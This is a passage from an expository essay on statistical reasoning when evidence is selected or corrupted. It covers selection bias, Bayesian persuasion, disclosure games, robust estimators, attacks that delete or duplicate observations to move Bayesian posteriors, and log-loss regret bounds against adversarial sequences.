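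Rasines and Young use admissions to show that one dataset can require both formulas. If a university official wants to estimate the ability of each admitted student, she should treat ability as random. If she wants the average ability of the whole population and has only the admitted students' grades, she is estimating one fixed number from truncated data. Suppose the population average is zero and individual grades vary around it with variance 1. The admitted students' grades then average 0.8. After seeing 1,000 of these grades, an official who ignores the selection estimates the population average at 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.03, and more data would shrink the standard deviation without correcting the estimate.

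A similar question arises when a drug company publishes only its most favourable trials. *A selection bias conflict and frequentist versus Bayesian viewpoints* (Mandel and Rinott, 2009) asks whether this selection should affect the company's conclusions as well as the public's. If the company tested one drug repeatedly, the public must correct for the missing trials, but the company has seen every trial and can update on all of them.

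### Right on average, wrong where it matters

Even when the usual formula is right for a random parameter, the guarantee holds only on average over the prior. Rasines and Young take a standard normal prior for θ and measurements with variance 0.2, and keep only the positive measurements. They then check how often a 90% credible interval contains the true θ at particular values of θ. Such an interval should contain θ with 90% posterior probability. At θ = −0.5, about 13% of measurements are positive, and the interval contains θ in only about 57% of those cases, compared with about 92% when the researcher keeps every measurement. Below about −0.67, it never contains the true value.

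Rasines and Young acknowledge that a purist can still defend these intervals. Negative values of θ seldom survive the selection, so the intervals are right 90% of the time, averaged over all the cases that survive. That defence is sound if θ really follows the prior, but it is weak if an opponent influences θ, because the opponent can then make the rare cases common.

Dividing by s(θ) makes the coverage much more even. David Harville takes a similar approach in *Bayesian Inference Is Unaffected by Selection: Fact or Fiction?* (2022), adjusting the likelihood by conditioning on the data having fallen in the selected range. The same calculation can also be read as ordinary updating from a prior proportional to π(θ)/s(θ). Rasines and Young suggest interpreting this prior as giving extra weight to the values of θ for which uncorrected inference is least reliable.

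Rasines and Young recommend the adjusted posterior to avoid possible bias, because it is often unclear whether a parameter counts as random or fixed. That seems sensible when somebody may have repeated an experiment until it worked. But a professor who applied the adjustment to students who each took the test once would estimate an ability of 0.1 when the right answer is 0.5.

Adjusting for selection doesn't remove the dependence on the prior either. Ordinarily, Bayesian and frequentist intervals agree for any reasonable prior once the sample is large enough. García Rasines and Young (2025), in *Local asymptotics of selection models with applications in Bayesian selective inference*, show that this agreement generally fails under selection. Even when the model includes the selection correctly, the posterior typically stays significantly miscalibrated in the frequentist sense.

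Yekutieli's simulation shows how a vague prior can fail even for random parameters. It contains 100,000 effects, most of them close to zero, each measured with standard normal noise. A standard screening procedure picks out the 932 that look most interesting. With the correct prior, 95% credible intervals contain 95.3% of the selected effects. With a flat prior, the intervals contain 95.1% of all 100,000 effects but only 65.4% of the selected ones.

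### The clever arguer

So far the selector has followed a mechanical rule, but a selector who wants the reasoner to reach a particular conclusion is more worrying. The essay *The Bottom Line* describes an auction of two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. A clever arguer offers to work for whichever owner bids more and argue that the diamond is in that owner's box. In the sequel, *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, on the site Read the Sequences, the arguer may make only true statements but may leave facts out.

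Suppose there are ten possible signs. Each appears with probability 60% if the box holds the diamond and 40% if it doesn't, independently of the others. The prior odds are even. The arguer reports four favourable signs and stops. A listener who updates on these alone multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 four times, which gives about 5.06 to 1, or a probability of about 84%.

If she knows that the arguer always reports every favourable sign, she also knows that the other six are absent. Each absent sign divides the odds by 1.5, so the final odds are 1.5⁴/1.5⁶ = 0.44 to 1. Her probability is 31%, lower than before the arguer spoke.

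The arguer may instead have time to report only four signs, and report four whenever at least four exist. The listener then learns only that at least four exist, which has a probability of 94.5% with the diamond and 61.8% without it.

| How the arguer chose the four signs | Probability of a diamond |
|---|---|
| Picked four signs before looking, and would have reported the result either way | 84% |
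| Reports four favourable signs whenever at least four exist | 60% |
| Reports every favourable sign | 31% |

The arguer's words and the facts about the box are the same in every row. If the listener thinks the arguer is equally likely to follow the second row's rule or the third's, her answer should be 55%. If she has no idea how the arguer chose, the words alone hardly constrain her answer.

*What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* makes the same point with a coin that lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time. Someone flips it ten times and says that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. If the speaker meant to report only those three flips, the probability that the coin favors heads is 89%. If the speaker reported all the heads, it is 6%. The listener should condition on the speaker's report, given how the speaker chose which flips to report, and not just on the three heads.

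The Monty Hall problem works the same way. A contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a prize, and the host opens another door to show an empty room. If the host always opens an empty door that the contestant didn't pick, she should switch. If the host always opens door 2, whatever is behind it, switching makes no difference. If the host opens a door only when she has already picked the prize, she should stay.

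The essay also warns against using selection as an excuse to ignore unwelcome evidence. Someone who has followed a dispute for years probably already knows the best arguments for her own side, so when an opponent presents a new fact, she has no reason to assume that undiscovered facts balance it. Selection matters most to someone who hears only one side of an unfamiliar question.

Courts deal with this by hearing both sides. If a second arguer reported all the unfavourable signs, the listener would see all ten and could update on them without modelling either arguer. This works less well when a question has many sides, or when both arguers want to withhold the same fact.

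In the table, the listener needs only a little arithmetic once she knows the arguer's rule. Real arguers' rules can be far harder to reason about. In *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard*, Demski identifies a mathematical obstacle even for an idealized Bayesian.

### A judge who knows the design

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows that a reasoner who knows exactly how the selector works can still end up serving the selector's interests. In the paper's example, a prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible. A judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and considers the two kinds of mistake equally bad. Both start with a 30% probability that the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor decides how to investigate, such as which tests to order and which witnesses to call, but must by law report the outcome fully and honestly.

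With no investigation, the judge always acquits. With one that reveals the truth, she convicts the 30% of defendants who are guilty. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that, out of 100 defendants, incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. An incriminating report then leaves the probability of guilt at exactly 50%, and the judge is indifferent between convicting and acquitting. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she then does what the prosecutor prefers. She convicts all 60, although she knows that half of them are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

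The judge reasons correctly. Her posterior is 50% for 60 defendants and zero for the other 40, which averages to her prior of 30%. Bayes' rule requires that average, but the prosecutor can otherwise choose how her posteriors are distributed. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a persuader can benefit whenever the decision maker wouldn't take the persuader's preferred action by default and small changes in her beliefs wouldn't change what she does. The prosecutor benefits by making some defendants look completely innocent, which loses no convictions, and raising suspicion of the rest just enough for the judge to convict them.

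The judge is right about 70 defendants out of 100, the same number as if she had ignored the prosecutor and acquitted everyone. With a correct model of who selected the evidence, she can't do worse on average than with no evidence, but here the prosecutor gets the entire benefit of the investigation.

The judge could do better by committing in advance to convict only when the probability of guilt is at least 95%. The prosecutor's best investigation would then incriminate the 30 guilty defendants and only 1.6 innocent ones on average, and the judge would be right about 98 times in 100. This works only if the commitment is binding. Otherwise, a judge who maximized expected value would convict a defendant who was 80% likely to be guilty, and a prosecutor who expected this would go back to the original design.

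### Can sceptical buyers force full disclosure?

A decision maker who understands the selector's motives can sometimes make the selector reveal the truth. Economists study this in persuasion games, in which sellers provide verifiable information to influence buyers (Milgrom, 2008, *What the Seller Won't Tell You*). *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) gives the classic result for a salesman who has data about a product and may conceal any of it but cannot lie. In equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing strategy alone, the buyer assumes the worst about anything the salesman withholds, and the salesman discloses everything that matters to the purchase.

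The diamond example illustrates this reasoning, which is known as unravelling. Suppose the arguer must either show the listener the complete list of ten signs or say nothing. If every arguer stayed silent, the listener's probability would remain at 50%. An arguer with six favourable signs could raise it to 69% by showing the list, so arguers with six or more will show it. Silence then means five or fewer favourable signs, and the listener's probability drops to 31%. Arguers with five signs now do better by showing their list, which raises the probability to 50%, and those with four do very slightly better. Once they also show their lists, silence lowers the probability to 13%, and repeating the reasoning lowers it to 7% and then 3%. Eventually, only an arguer with no favourable signs has nothing to gain from showing the list.

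The listener doesn't need to know the arguer's habits for this to work, but she must know what the arguer could have shown her. Milgrom notes that the buyer in the model can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." If the buyer can take in only a limited number of facts, there is instead an equilibrium in which the salesman reports the best ones and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one reported. An example is the arguer with time for four signs, where the listener's correct answer was 60%.

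Unravelling also fails if a seller may have no evidence and can't prove that they have none. Suppose a product's quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and half of all sellers have a test result that they can show. Sellers without a result must stay silent, and buyers can't tell them from sellers who are hiding bad results. Unravelling stops when buyers will pay about 41 for a product whose seller shows no result. Sellers with results below that stay silent, so a product worth 5 sells for about 41, although buyers pay the right price on average.

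*Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (Jiang, 2019) traces this kind of failure to a 1985 model by Dye and studies a version with no limit on the amount of evidence. New hedge funds trade privately before they seek outside investors, who don't know when the trading began. A manager can therefore drop the bad early weeks and show only the later record. Sceptical investors discount what they see, but they can never rule out a longer record that began with worse results. In Jiang's model the manager may disclose some early losses that would be easy to omit, because if everyone with a poor record showed nothing, an empty report would look so bad that a manager with only slightly poor results would do better to show them all.

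Disclosure may also cost money. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) finds that a fully revealing equilibrium exists as long as the cost never exceeds the value implied by the worst possible information. Even then, other equilibria may exist in which sellers reveal only part of what they know.

Milgrom's buyer can purchase a little more whenever the evidence improves a little, which gives the salesman a reason to reveal every good fact. A judge, however, can only convict or acquit. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) finds that senders can hold back some information when the decision maker has a limited number of actions. Under certain conditions, a sender who only chooses which true facts to disclose does as well as one who, like Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor, can commit to a design in advance. Scepticism therefore works best when decision makers can adjust their response in small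 steps and know what evidence exists.

### When selection can be ignored

A simple test tells a reasoner whether she can leave the selector out of her likelihood. Suppose she sees some data d and is comparing hypotheses h. Then

P(she sees d | h) = P(d is true | h) × P(the selector shows her d | d is true, h).

A reasoner who ignores selection uses P(d is true | h) and drops the last factor. This is safe if that factor is the same under every hypothesis. Otherwise, her odds are wrong by the ratio of its values. For the arguer who reports every favourable sign, the factor is the probability that the other six signs are absent. That is 0.4⁶, or about 0.004, if the box holds the diamond and 0.6⁶, or about 0.047, if it doesn't. The listener's 5.06 to 1 was therefore too high by a factor of 11.

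The factor is constant when the reasoner has all the data and then chooses what to study, as with the researcher's 20 drugs. It is also constant when the selector decided what to report before looking, or used only information that the reasoner can also see. The professor can ignore the admission rule because it depends only on a test score she knows, but not unreported resits, whose number depends on ability.

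A model can pass this test and still be wrong elsewhere. The million-option search passed because the reasoner saw every score, but it still led her astray because she was wrong about the noise. A correct likelihood doesn't guarantee a good outcome either, as the judge found.

A reasoner who can't tell how the evidence was selected may be able to select it herself. For example, the listener could pick four of the ten signs at random and require the arguer to say truthfully whether each is present. If all four are, her 84% is justified.

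## How far can a few corrupted observations move a posterior?

The listener who picks four signs at random is safe from a selective arguer only if the answers she gets are true. Data from many sources often include false entries, because a sensor fails, a clerk types three extra zeros, or a competitor submits invented results. Robust statistics studies how much harm such entries can do. Its methods need only a limit on how much of the data is corrupt, not a model of who corrupted it or why.

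### One bad value in a hundred

Suppose a laboratory measures a quantity θ 100 times, with normal noise of standard deviation 1. The true value is 0. Ninety-nine of the measurements lie close to 0 and average 0, but a recording error has turned the last one into 1,000. The analyst starts with a flat prior, which favours no value of θ over any other. Her posterior is then normal, with a mean of 10 (the average of the measurements) and a standard deviation of 1/√100 = 0.1. She is almost certain that θ lies between 9.7 and 10.3, although none of her measurements is near 10.

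This happens because the normal log-likelihood penalizes a hypothesis by half its squared distance from each measurement. The hypothesis θ = 0 fits 99 measurements very well but incurs a penalty of 500,000 for the last one. The hypothesis θ = 10 incurs 50 for each of the 99 and 490,050 for the last, for a total of 495,000. That total is lower by 5,000, and a difference of only 5 means odds of about 150 to 1 in favor of the hypothesis with the lower penalty.

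When the noise level is known, the width of the posterior depends only on the number of measurements, so it doesn't warn the analyst that a value is corrupted. If she also had to estimate the noise, she would put it at about 100, and her posterior would be centred on 10 with a standard deviation of about 10. She would no longer be confident in a wrong answer, but the one bad value would keep her from learning much from the other 99.

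The median, the middle value of the sorted measurements, moves by only about 0.013. If the recording error had produced 1,000,000 instead of 1,000, the posterior would have centred on 10,000, but the median would have moved no further.

### Measuring the damage

The standard model of bad data comes from Huber (1992), in *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, a paper that first appeared in 1964. In Huber's contamination model, the observations come from the mixture

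(1 − ε) × F + ε × N,

where F is the distribution the statistician meant to sample, N can be any distribution at all, and ε is the contaminated share. An opponent in this model can add bad values but can't see the good ones or remove them. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, work with a stronger opponent, who inspects the whole sample and then replaces up to a share ε of it with anything.

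The influence function describes the effect of a very small amount of contamination. Huber (1972), in *The 1972 Wald Lecture Robust Statistics*, presents it, under the name "influence curve", as a heuristic tool for judging estimators. For an estimator T and a contaminating value x, it is

IF(x) = limit, as ε → 0, of [T((1 − ε)F + εδₓ) − T(F)] / ε,

where δₓ puts all its probability on x. For the mean, this is the distance from x to the true mean, so it has no upper limit. For the median of a standard normal distribution, it is +1.25 or −1.25, depending only on which side x falls. Multiplying by ε gives the approximate shift. With ε = 0.01 and x = 1,000, that is 10 for the mean and 0.0125 for the median, as in the laboratory example.

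An estimate's breakdown point is the smallest share of observations that must be corrupted to move it arbitrarily far. One corrupted value is enough to do this to the mean, so the mean of n observations has a breakdown point of 1/n. The median has a breakdown point of 1/2. This is the highest possible for any location estimate that shifts along with the data (Marusic, Avella Medina and Rush, 2025, *A theoretical framework for M-posteriors*), because once half the data are corrupted, there is no way to tell from the data alone which half that is.

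Contamination below the breakdown point can still shift the median. In Huber's model, the shift is largest when all the bad values are on one side. The median of a standard normal distribution then moves from 0 to the point m where (1 − ε) × Φ(m) = 1/2. Here ε is the contaminated fraction and Φ(m) is the normal probability of a value below m. The shift is 0.0127 at 1% contamination, 0.14 at 10% and 0.97 at 40%. The stronger opponent can also remove good values from the other side, which roughly doubles the shift at 1% contamination, to 0.025.

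At 1% contamination, no estimator can guarantee an error below 0.0127. Diakonikolas and Kane explain that if two normal distributions are close enough together, an opponent can contaminate each of them so that the two mixtures are identical. At 1% contamination, this works for means up to about 0.025 apart. Even with unlimited data, the statistician can't tell which mean is true, so her estimate must be off by at least half the gap for one of them.

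Corruption therefore matters more as the sample grows. The analyst's posterior standard deviation falls from 0.1 with 100 observations to 0.01 with 10,000 and 0.001 with a million. The possible error from 1% contamination stays at 0.0127 even for the best estimator, and with a million observations that is more than 12 posterior standard deviations.

### Many unknowns at once

Most problems have more than one unknown. Suppose each observation has 10,000 coordinates with independent unit noise, and the statistician estimates the mean of each coordinate by its median. An opponent who controls 1% of the data can place every bad point far out in all the coordinates at once. Each median then moves by 0.0127, but the full estimate moves by 0.0127 × √10,000 = 1.27. Diakonikolas and Kane show that in d dimensions, with a fraction ε of the data corrupted, the error of this method can grow in proportion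 to ε√d. The same is true of the geometric median, which is the point with the smallest total distance to the observations.

The coordinate-by-coordinate median hasn't broken down in the technical sense, because its error is still bounded. *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model* (2015) uses it as an example of an estimator that can have a high breakdown point and still have a larger error than necessary. According to *Confidence regions and minimax rates in outlier-robust estimation on the probability simplex* (2019), statisticians until recently stated their guarantees almost entirely in terms of breakdown points and influence functions. The best achievable error is of order √(d/n) + ε, and neither of these medians attains it.

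A more elaborate estimator, Tukey's median, does attain it. It chooses a point close to the middle of the data in every direction, not just along the coordinate axes. But computing it exactly is NP-hard, so nobody expects to find an exact method that stays fast as the number of dimensions grows.

Corrupted observations are hard to filter out when they are coordinated. In 10,000 dimensions, a typical uncorrupted observation lies about √10,000 = 100 from the mean, because small errors in many coordinates add up, so a corrupted point at that distance looks ordinary. Corrupted points in random directions mostly cancel out, but if they make up 1% of the data and all lie in the same direction, they move the average by 1. A method that examines one observation at a time will discard extreme values but keep all of these points.

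Newer algorithms look for coordination among the corrupted points. In the shared direction, these points add about 0.01 × 100² = 100 to a variance that should be 1. The algorithms find the direction with the largest variance, remove or down-weight points that lie far out along it, and repeat until no direction has too much variance. They may discard some uncorrupted points and keep some corrupted ones, but the corrupted points that remain can't move the average far. For noise with tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, Diakonikolas and Kane give an error proportional to ε√log(1/ε), whatever the dimension. Leaving out the constant factor, that is about 0.02 at 1% contamination. If the statistician knows only that the noise has variance of at most 1, the error is proportional to √ε, or about 0.1.

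The first such algorithms needed far too much data and computing time. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2017), in *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical*, reduced both and reported good results on synthetic and real data. But as *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study* (2025) points out, the guarantees still assume a sample of order d/ε², which is 100 million observations in this example. With fewer, even the average of the uncorrupted observations is off by more than ε.

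### What can a Bayesian do about outliers?

The laboratory analyst went wrong because her likelihood gave recording errors almost no probability. Bayesians usually respond to this problem by changing the likelihood. Marusic and colleagues describe two long-standing ways to do this, along with priors that penalize large parameter values.

One defence is to use a heavy-tailed likelihood, such as Student's t-distribution. Under a normal likelihood, an observation pulls the estimate towards itself in proportion to the distance between them. With a t-distribution of scale 1 and 4 degrees of freedom, the pull is strongest at a distance of 2 and then falls towards zero, so the measurement of 1,000 has almost no effect.

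The analyst can also give outliers their own component in the model, for example by assuming that each measurement has a 95% chance of coming from the usual normal curve around θ and a 5% chance of coming from one with a standard deviation of 100. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that each measurement came from each curve, and a measurement of 1,000 is far too distant to have come from the usual one.

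Other methods change the updating rule. A tempered posterior raises the likelihood to a power α between 0 and 1,

P(θ | x) ∝ π(θ) × f(x₁ | θ)^α × … × f(xₙ | θ)^α,

where π(θ) is the prior and f the likelihood of one observation. This treats n observations as though they were only αn. The coarsened posterior, which Miller and Dunson proposed in 2019, assumes that the recorded data are only close to data the model could have produced. In its most common approximate form it is a tempered posterior whose power shrinks as n grows, so the reasoner's confidence levels off instead of increasing forever.

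Tempering makes the analyst less confident without correcting her estimate. Marusic and colleagues prove that, in large samples, raising every observation's likelihood to the same power α changes only the spread of the posterior and leaves its centre at the usual estimate. In the laboratory, the posterior would still centre on 10. To bring the true value within two standard deviations, the analyst would need α = 0.0004, which would give all 100 measurements together a twenty-fifth of the weight of one untempered measurement.

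Marusic and colleagues study a more flexible family, which they call M-posteriors. These replace the negative log-likelihood with a loss function ρ chosen for its robustness:

P(θ | x) ∝ π(θ) × exp(−ρ(x₁, θ) − … − ρ(xₙ, θ)).

Huber's loss, for example, equals half the squared distance up to a threshold and grows linearly beyond it, so its slope, which sets how hard an observation pulls on the estimate, never exceeds the threshold. Marusic and colleagues prove that the posterior's influence function can be bounded only if this pull is bounded. With an uninformative prior and a convex loss of this kind, the posterior has a breakdown point of 1/2, like the median.

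The following table shows how far each method's estimate moves from the true value of 0 on two corrupted datasets. In the first, one measurement in 100 equals 1,000. In the second, ten in 100 equal 3. The uncorrupted measurements follow a standard normal distribution, and the prior is flat.

| Method | One value at 1,000 | Ten values at 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal likelihood | 10 | 0.30 |
| Tempered normal likelihood, any α | 10 | 0.30 |
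| Separate outlier component | about 0 | 0.30 |
| Student's t, 4 degrees of freedom | about 0 | 0.17 |
| Huber's loss, threshold 1.5 | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| Median | 0.013 | 0.14 |

The outlier component fully handles the wild value but doesn't help with the cluster. Under the model, a measurement 3 standard deviations out is still about 20 times likelier to be an ordinary measurement with a large error than an outlier, because the outlier component spreads its probability over hundreds of units. A person looking at a chart would notice that ten identical strays can't be chance, but the likelihood treats each measurement separately and has no term for outliers that arrive together. The analyst's posterior again has a standard deviation of about 0.1, so the true value is 3 standard deviations from its mean.

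An opponent who knows the model will therefore avoid extreme values. Against the outlier component, the opponent would keep the corrupted values within about 3.9 standard deviations of the centre, the distance at which the two explanations are equally likely. Against the t-distribution, the opponent would place them about 2 from the centre, where their pull is greatest and where many uncorrupted values also lie. The analyst could add a component for a tight cluster at an unknown location, which would detect ten values at 3, but the opponent could then spread them between 2 and 3.5.

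Robust losses also have drawbacks. Marusic and colleagues show that a posterior which down-weights unlikely observations can settle on the wrong value even when all the data are clean. In their example, the data follow an exponential distribution, and the method treats part of its long right tail as error. A correction exists, but it requires knowing what clean data look like. They also find that combining a robust convex loss with a prior whose tails are lighter than exponential produces a posterior that can't be moved arbitrarily far even by changing every observation. They reasonably regard this as undesirable, since even a large amount of clean data couldn't move such a posterior arbitrarily far.

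A more cautious option is to report a range of answers. Bayarri and Berger (1998), in *Robust Bayesian analysis of selection models*, consider data selected by a rule the analyst knows only roughly. They calculate the highest and lowest posterior values that any rule between two limits could give. The listener in the diamond example could similarly say that her probability lies between 31% and 84%, depending on how the arguer chose the signs. That would be honest, but she still wouldn't know which box to bid on.

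### Deleting and duplicating true observations

All these methods look for values that don't belong. Carreau and colleagues and Naveiro and colleagues consider an attacker who never invents a value and only deletes or duplicates real observations. The victim's posterior becomes

P_w(θ | x) ∝ π(θ) × f(x₁ | θ)^w₁ × … × f(xₙ | θ)^wₙ,

where wᵢ is 0 if the attacker deletes observation i, 1 if it stays as it is, and 2 if a second copy appears. This is the formula for tempering, except that each observation has its own power. A single power shared by all the observations changes only the spread, but separate powers can move the centre as well, and the attacker chooses them for that purpose.

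A budget limits the total number of deletions and extra copies, since a large change would be easier to notice. In the basic version, the victim doesn't suspect an attack, and the attacker knows the data, the prior and the likelihood. An attacker who aims to change a decision also knows how the victim values the outcomes.

Carreau and colleagues began with a simulated regression of 100 observations and tried to move its slope from 0.3 to zero. Changing 20 observations made the posterior overlap heavily with the attacker's target distribution, and changing 30 made the means of the two distributions almost the same. The attack was much more effective on noisy data. Ten changes had hardly any effect when the points lay close to the true line, but they lowered the slope to about 0.05 when the noise standard deviation was 1. Noisy data contain more points that pull the slope strongly up or down,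 so the attacker has more to choose from.

They then attacked a model of Boston house prices fitted to 404 houses. The coefficient for the number of rooms had a posterior mean of 3.2, and 30 changes reduced it to 0.8. The attack mostly removed expensive houses with many rooms and cheap houses with few. The coefficient for the age of the house barely changed, so an analyst who checked it would have seen nothing odd.

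Keeping the prior secret gave little protection. An attack designed for one prior still reduced the rooms coefficient from 3.15 to 0.75 when the victim used a different, vaguer one. With a strong prior (mean 3, variance 0.01), the coefficient fell only to between 1.4 and 1.6. But that prior was already close to the clean-data estimate, and an equally strong prior centred on the wrong value would have limited the influence of clean data just as much.

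A trial in Mexico randomly assigned 16,560 businesses to receive microcredit or not. On the original data, the estimated effect on profit was −4.71, with a 95% credible interval from roughly −16.5 to 7.1, so the effect could easily have been zero. Changing 20 observations, or 0.12% of the data, moved the estimate to 6.28 and the interval to 0.02 to 12.43. A policymaker who looked only at whether the interval included zero would then conclude that microcredit raises profit.

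Much of this vulnerability comes from ordinary outliers. Carreau and colleagues mention an extreme value among the treated businesses whose removal alone shifts the estimate considerably. The best 20 changes moved the estimate by 1.8 posterior standard deviations, but would have moved it by only about half of one if profits had followed the normal curve that the model assumes. The changes also cut the posterior standard deviation from 6.02 to 3.22, because the estimated noise variance fell by about 70%. A heavy-tailed likelihood would probably have made this attack much harder, though Carreau and colleagues didn't test one.

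Naveiro and colleagues tested how deleting observations changes the results of a model of soil pollution along the river Meuse. The model estimates how frequent flooding affects the concentration of zinc at 152 sites. With all the sites included, the estimate was 0.42, with an interval from 0.18 to 0.66. Deleting 20 sites reduced it to 0.05, with an interval from −0.21 to 0.30. The deleted sites were spread along the river and weren't simply those with the most extreme readings. Naveiro and colleagues also tried deleting the 20 sites that individually gave the most support to a flooding effect. This was less effective, leaving a median estimate of 0.27 and an interval still above zero. Only eight sites were in both sets. The size of the change depended on the combined effect of the chosen observations, as it did with the bad points in 10,000 dimensions.

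Attackers can also target the reported uncertainty. In a simulated regression with 200 observations, Naveiro and colleagues raised the posterior variance of one coefficient from 0.014 to between 0.22 and 0.28, while its mean stayed within about 0.15 of the original. This took 100 changes, half the number of observations, so it would be hard to hide. But it shows that a wide posterior is no more trustworthy than a narrow one if someone else has chosen the data. An attacker may widen the posterior to make the victim postpone a decision.

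In their last experiment, the attacker tries to change a decision. A regulator uses radon measurements from 919 homes in Minnesota to decide whether a new home in Lake County needs treatment. Treatment costs 2,000, and the expected health cost of doing nothing is 2,188, so the regulator should require it. The attacker can only delete homes from the data, and only homes outside Lake County. Deleting seven homes in five other counties lowers the expected health cost to 1,976, and the regulator decides to do nothing. Deleting six makes the two costs equal but doesn't reverse the decision.

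Homes in other counties matter because the model is hierarchical, which means it treats counties as similar and uses data from all of them to estimate the radon level in each. This makes estimates for small counties more accurate when the data are clean, but here it also let the attacker influence one county's estimate through data from others. Most of the effect came from a lower predicted radon level in Lake County, and the rest from a lower estimate of how much homes vary, which made very high readings seem less likely.

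Naveiro and colleagues chose Lake County because the decision there was fairly close. On the clean data, the wrong choice costs the regulator 188 on average, or about 9% of the price of treatment. An attacker with such a small budget can reverse close decisions, which are usually the ones where a mistake does the least harm. The microcredit result is more worrying, because an official might expand a whole programme because of an interval that barely excludes zero.

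Carreau and colleagues consider removing duplicates as a simple defence. This would discard good data, because many datasets contain genuine duplicates, and it would not stop an attacker who only deletes records. Deletions are also much harder to detect, since every remaining record is authentic. Naveiro and colleagues suggest that analysts could run the same calculation on their own data to find how few deletions would reverse a decision. The regulator would learn that seven deletions are enough and might then take more measurements in Lake County before deciding.

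A robust estimator reduces the effect of deletions but doesn't remove it. Suppose the data are perfectly normal with standard deviation 1, and an attacker deletes the highest 1%. The mean falls by 0.027. With more than about 5,500 observations, that is over two posterior standard deviations, enough to overturn many published conclusions. The median falls by 0.0125, which exceeds two of its standard errors with more than about 40,000 observations.

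### What the guarantees leave out

The guarantees of robust statistics bound the error in terms of the fraction of the data that is corrupted, whatever the corrupted entries contain. They require most of the data to be honest, so they can't cover a sequence written entirely by an adversary. They also apply to quantities that many observations determine together, such as a mean or a regression coefficient, whereas a search ends with someone acting on a single option.

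In the million-option search, only 100 options (0.01%) had unusually noisy scores. This contamination moves the median of all the scores by less than 0.0002. Yet the option with the highest score, which is the one acted on, was almost certainly one of those 100. Likewise, an input designed to fool a finished model can succeed even if all of the training data were clean.

Robust estimates protect a search if the limit on corruption holds for each option separately. Suppose 100 reviewers score each option with noise of standard deviation 1, and at most ten of the scores for any option are corrupt. Each option's median score is then off by at most about 0.25, apart from ordinary sampling error. This bound holds for every option at once, so it does not grow with the number of options the search compares.

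Limiting the share of corrupted scores in the whole dataset isn't enough to protect every option. If a million options have 100 scores each, there are 100 million scores in total. An opponent who can corrupt 1% of them can replace every score for 10,000 options, and the attack succeeds if the search selects any one of those options.

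## What does Bayes guarantee when an adversary writes the whole data sequence?

The reviewers' median scores were safe because at least 90 of the 100 reviewers were honest. Now suppose an adversary writes every observation, knows the forecaster's method, and may choose each observation after seeing the forecast for it. A Bayesian forecaster still has a guarantee that requires neither realizability nor a limit on corruption.

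### A bound that holds for every sequence

The guarantee concerns log loss. Before each observation, a forecaster assigns a probability to every possible outcome. Her loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability she assigned to the outcome that occurred. This is 0.69 nats if she assigned it 50% and 4.6 nats if she assigned it 1%. Her regret is her total loss minus the total loss of the best single hypothesis in her prior.

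A Bayesian's forecast is the average of her hypotheses' forecasts, weighted by their posterior probabilities. Ryabko (2019), in *Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors*, calls this kind of forecaster a mixture predictor. Multiplying her successive forecasts together gives the probability that her prior as a whole assigned to the sequence x:

M(x) = w₁P₁(x) + w₂P₂(x) + …

Here w₁ is the prior weight of the first hypothesis and P₁(x) is the probability it gave to the whole sequence. No term is negative, so the sum is at least as large as the term for any one hypothesis h. Taking negative logarithms gives

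−log M(x) ≤ −log Pₕ(x) + log(1/wₕ).

The left side is the Bayesian's total log loss, and the first term on the right is the total log loss of h. Her loss therefore exceeds that of h by at most log(1/wₕ), and the proof requires no assumption about where x came from. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) describes this as arguably the simplest result in the study of sequential prediction.

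With 1,000 equally weighted hypotheses, the Bayesian mixture's total log loss exceeds that of the best hypothesis by at most log 1,000, or about 6.9 nats, whether the sequence has a hundred observations or ten million. Even a hypothesis with a prior weight of one in a billion can beat the mixture by only 20.7 nats. The Bayesian suffers a large loss on an observation only if the hypotheses she weights heavily gave it a low probability. Those hypotheses then lose weight to any that gave it a higher probability, so the adversary can't keep causing her large losses without also causing them for the best hypothesis.

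However, the comparison uses the data as recorded. Moving her estimate to 10 helped the laboratory analyst forecast her recorded measurements, even though the true value was 0.

The bound is more useful if the adversary chooses only the questions, and the answers come from one of the hypotheses in the prior. Foster and Rakhlin show that, with N equally weighted hypotheses, the Kullback–Leibler divergences between the true answer probabilities and the forecasts then add up to at most log N on average. Suppose the protein engineer has 1,000 equally weighted models, one of which is right, and measures each protein that her search proposes before searching again. However the search chooses proteins, she should expect at most about seven proposals for which this divergence is a nat or more. This protects her against the search, but only if one of her models is right (realizability) and she measures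 after every proposal. If she acts only once, on the first proposal, her forecast for that protein may be one of those that are off by this much.

### The best hypothesis may be a poor one

Suppose a forecaster predicts a sequence of ones and zeros, and her hypotheses are all the fixed biases a coin could have, with a uniform prior. After k ones in n observations, she uses Laplace's formula and assigns probability (k + 1)/(n + 2) to the next observation being a one. No single bias has positive weight under this prior, but a similar bound holds. The mixture treats all n + 1 possible counts of ones as equally likely, so its regret on any sequence of length n is at most log(n + 1). For 1,000 observations, that is again 6.9 nats.

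The adversary writes 500 ones followed by 500 zeros. The mixture loses about 696 nats in total, and the best fixed bias, 50%, loses 693. The regret is only about 3 nats over 1,000 observations because every fixed bias also predicts this sequence badly. About 690 of the mixture's 696 nats come from the second half. It gives the first zero a probability of 1/502, and it assigns a higher probability to a one than to a zero until the sequence ends.

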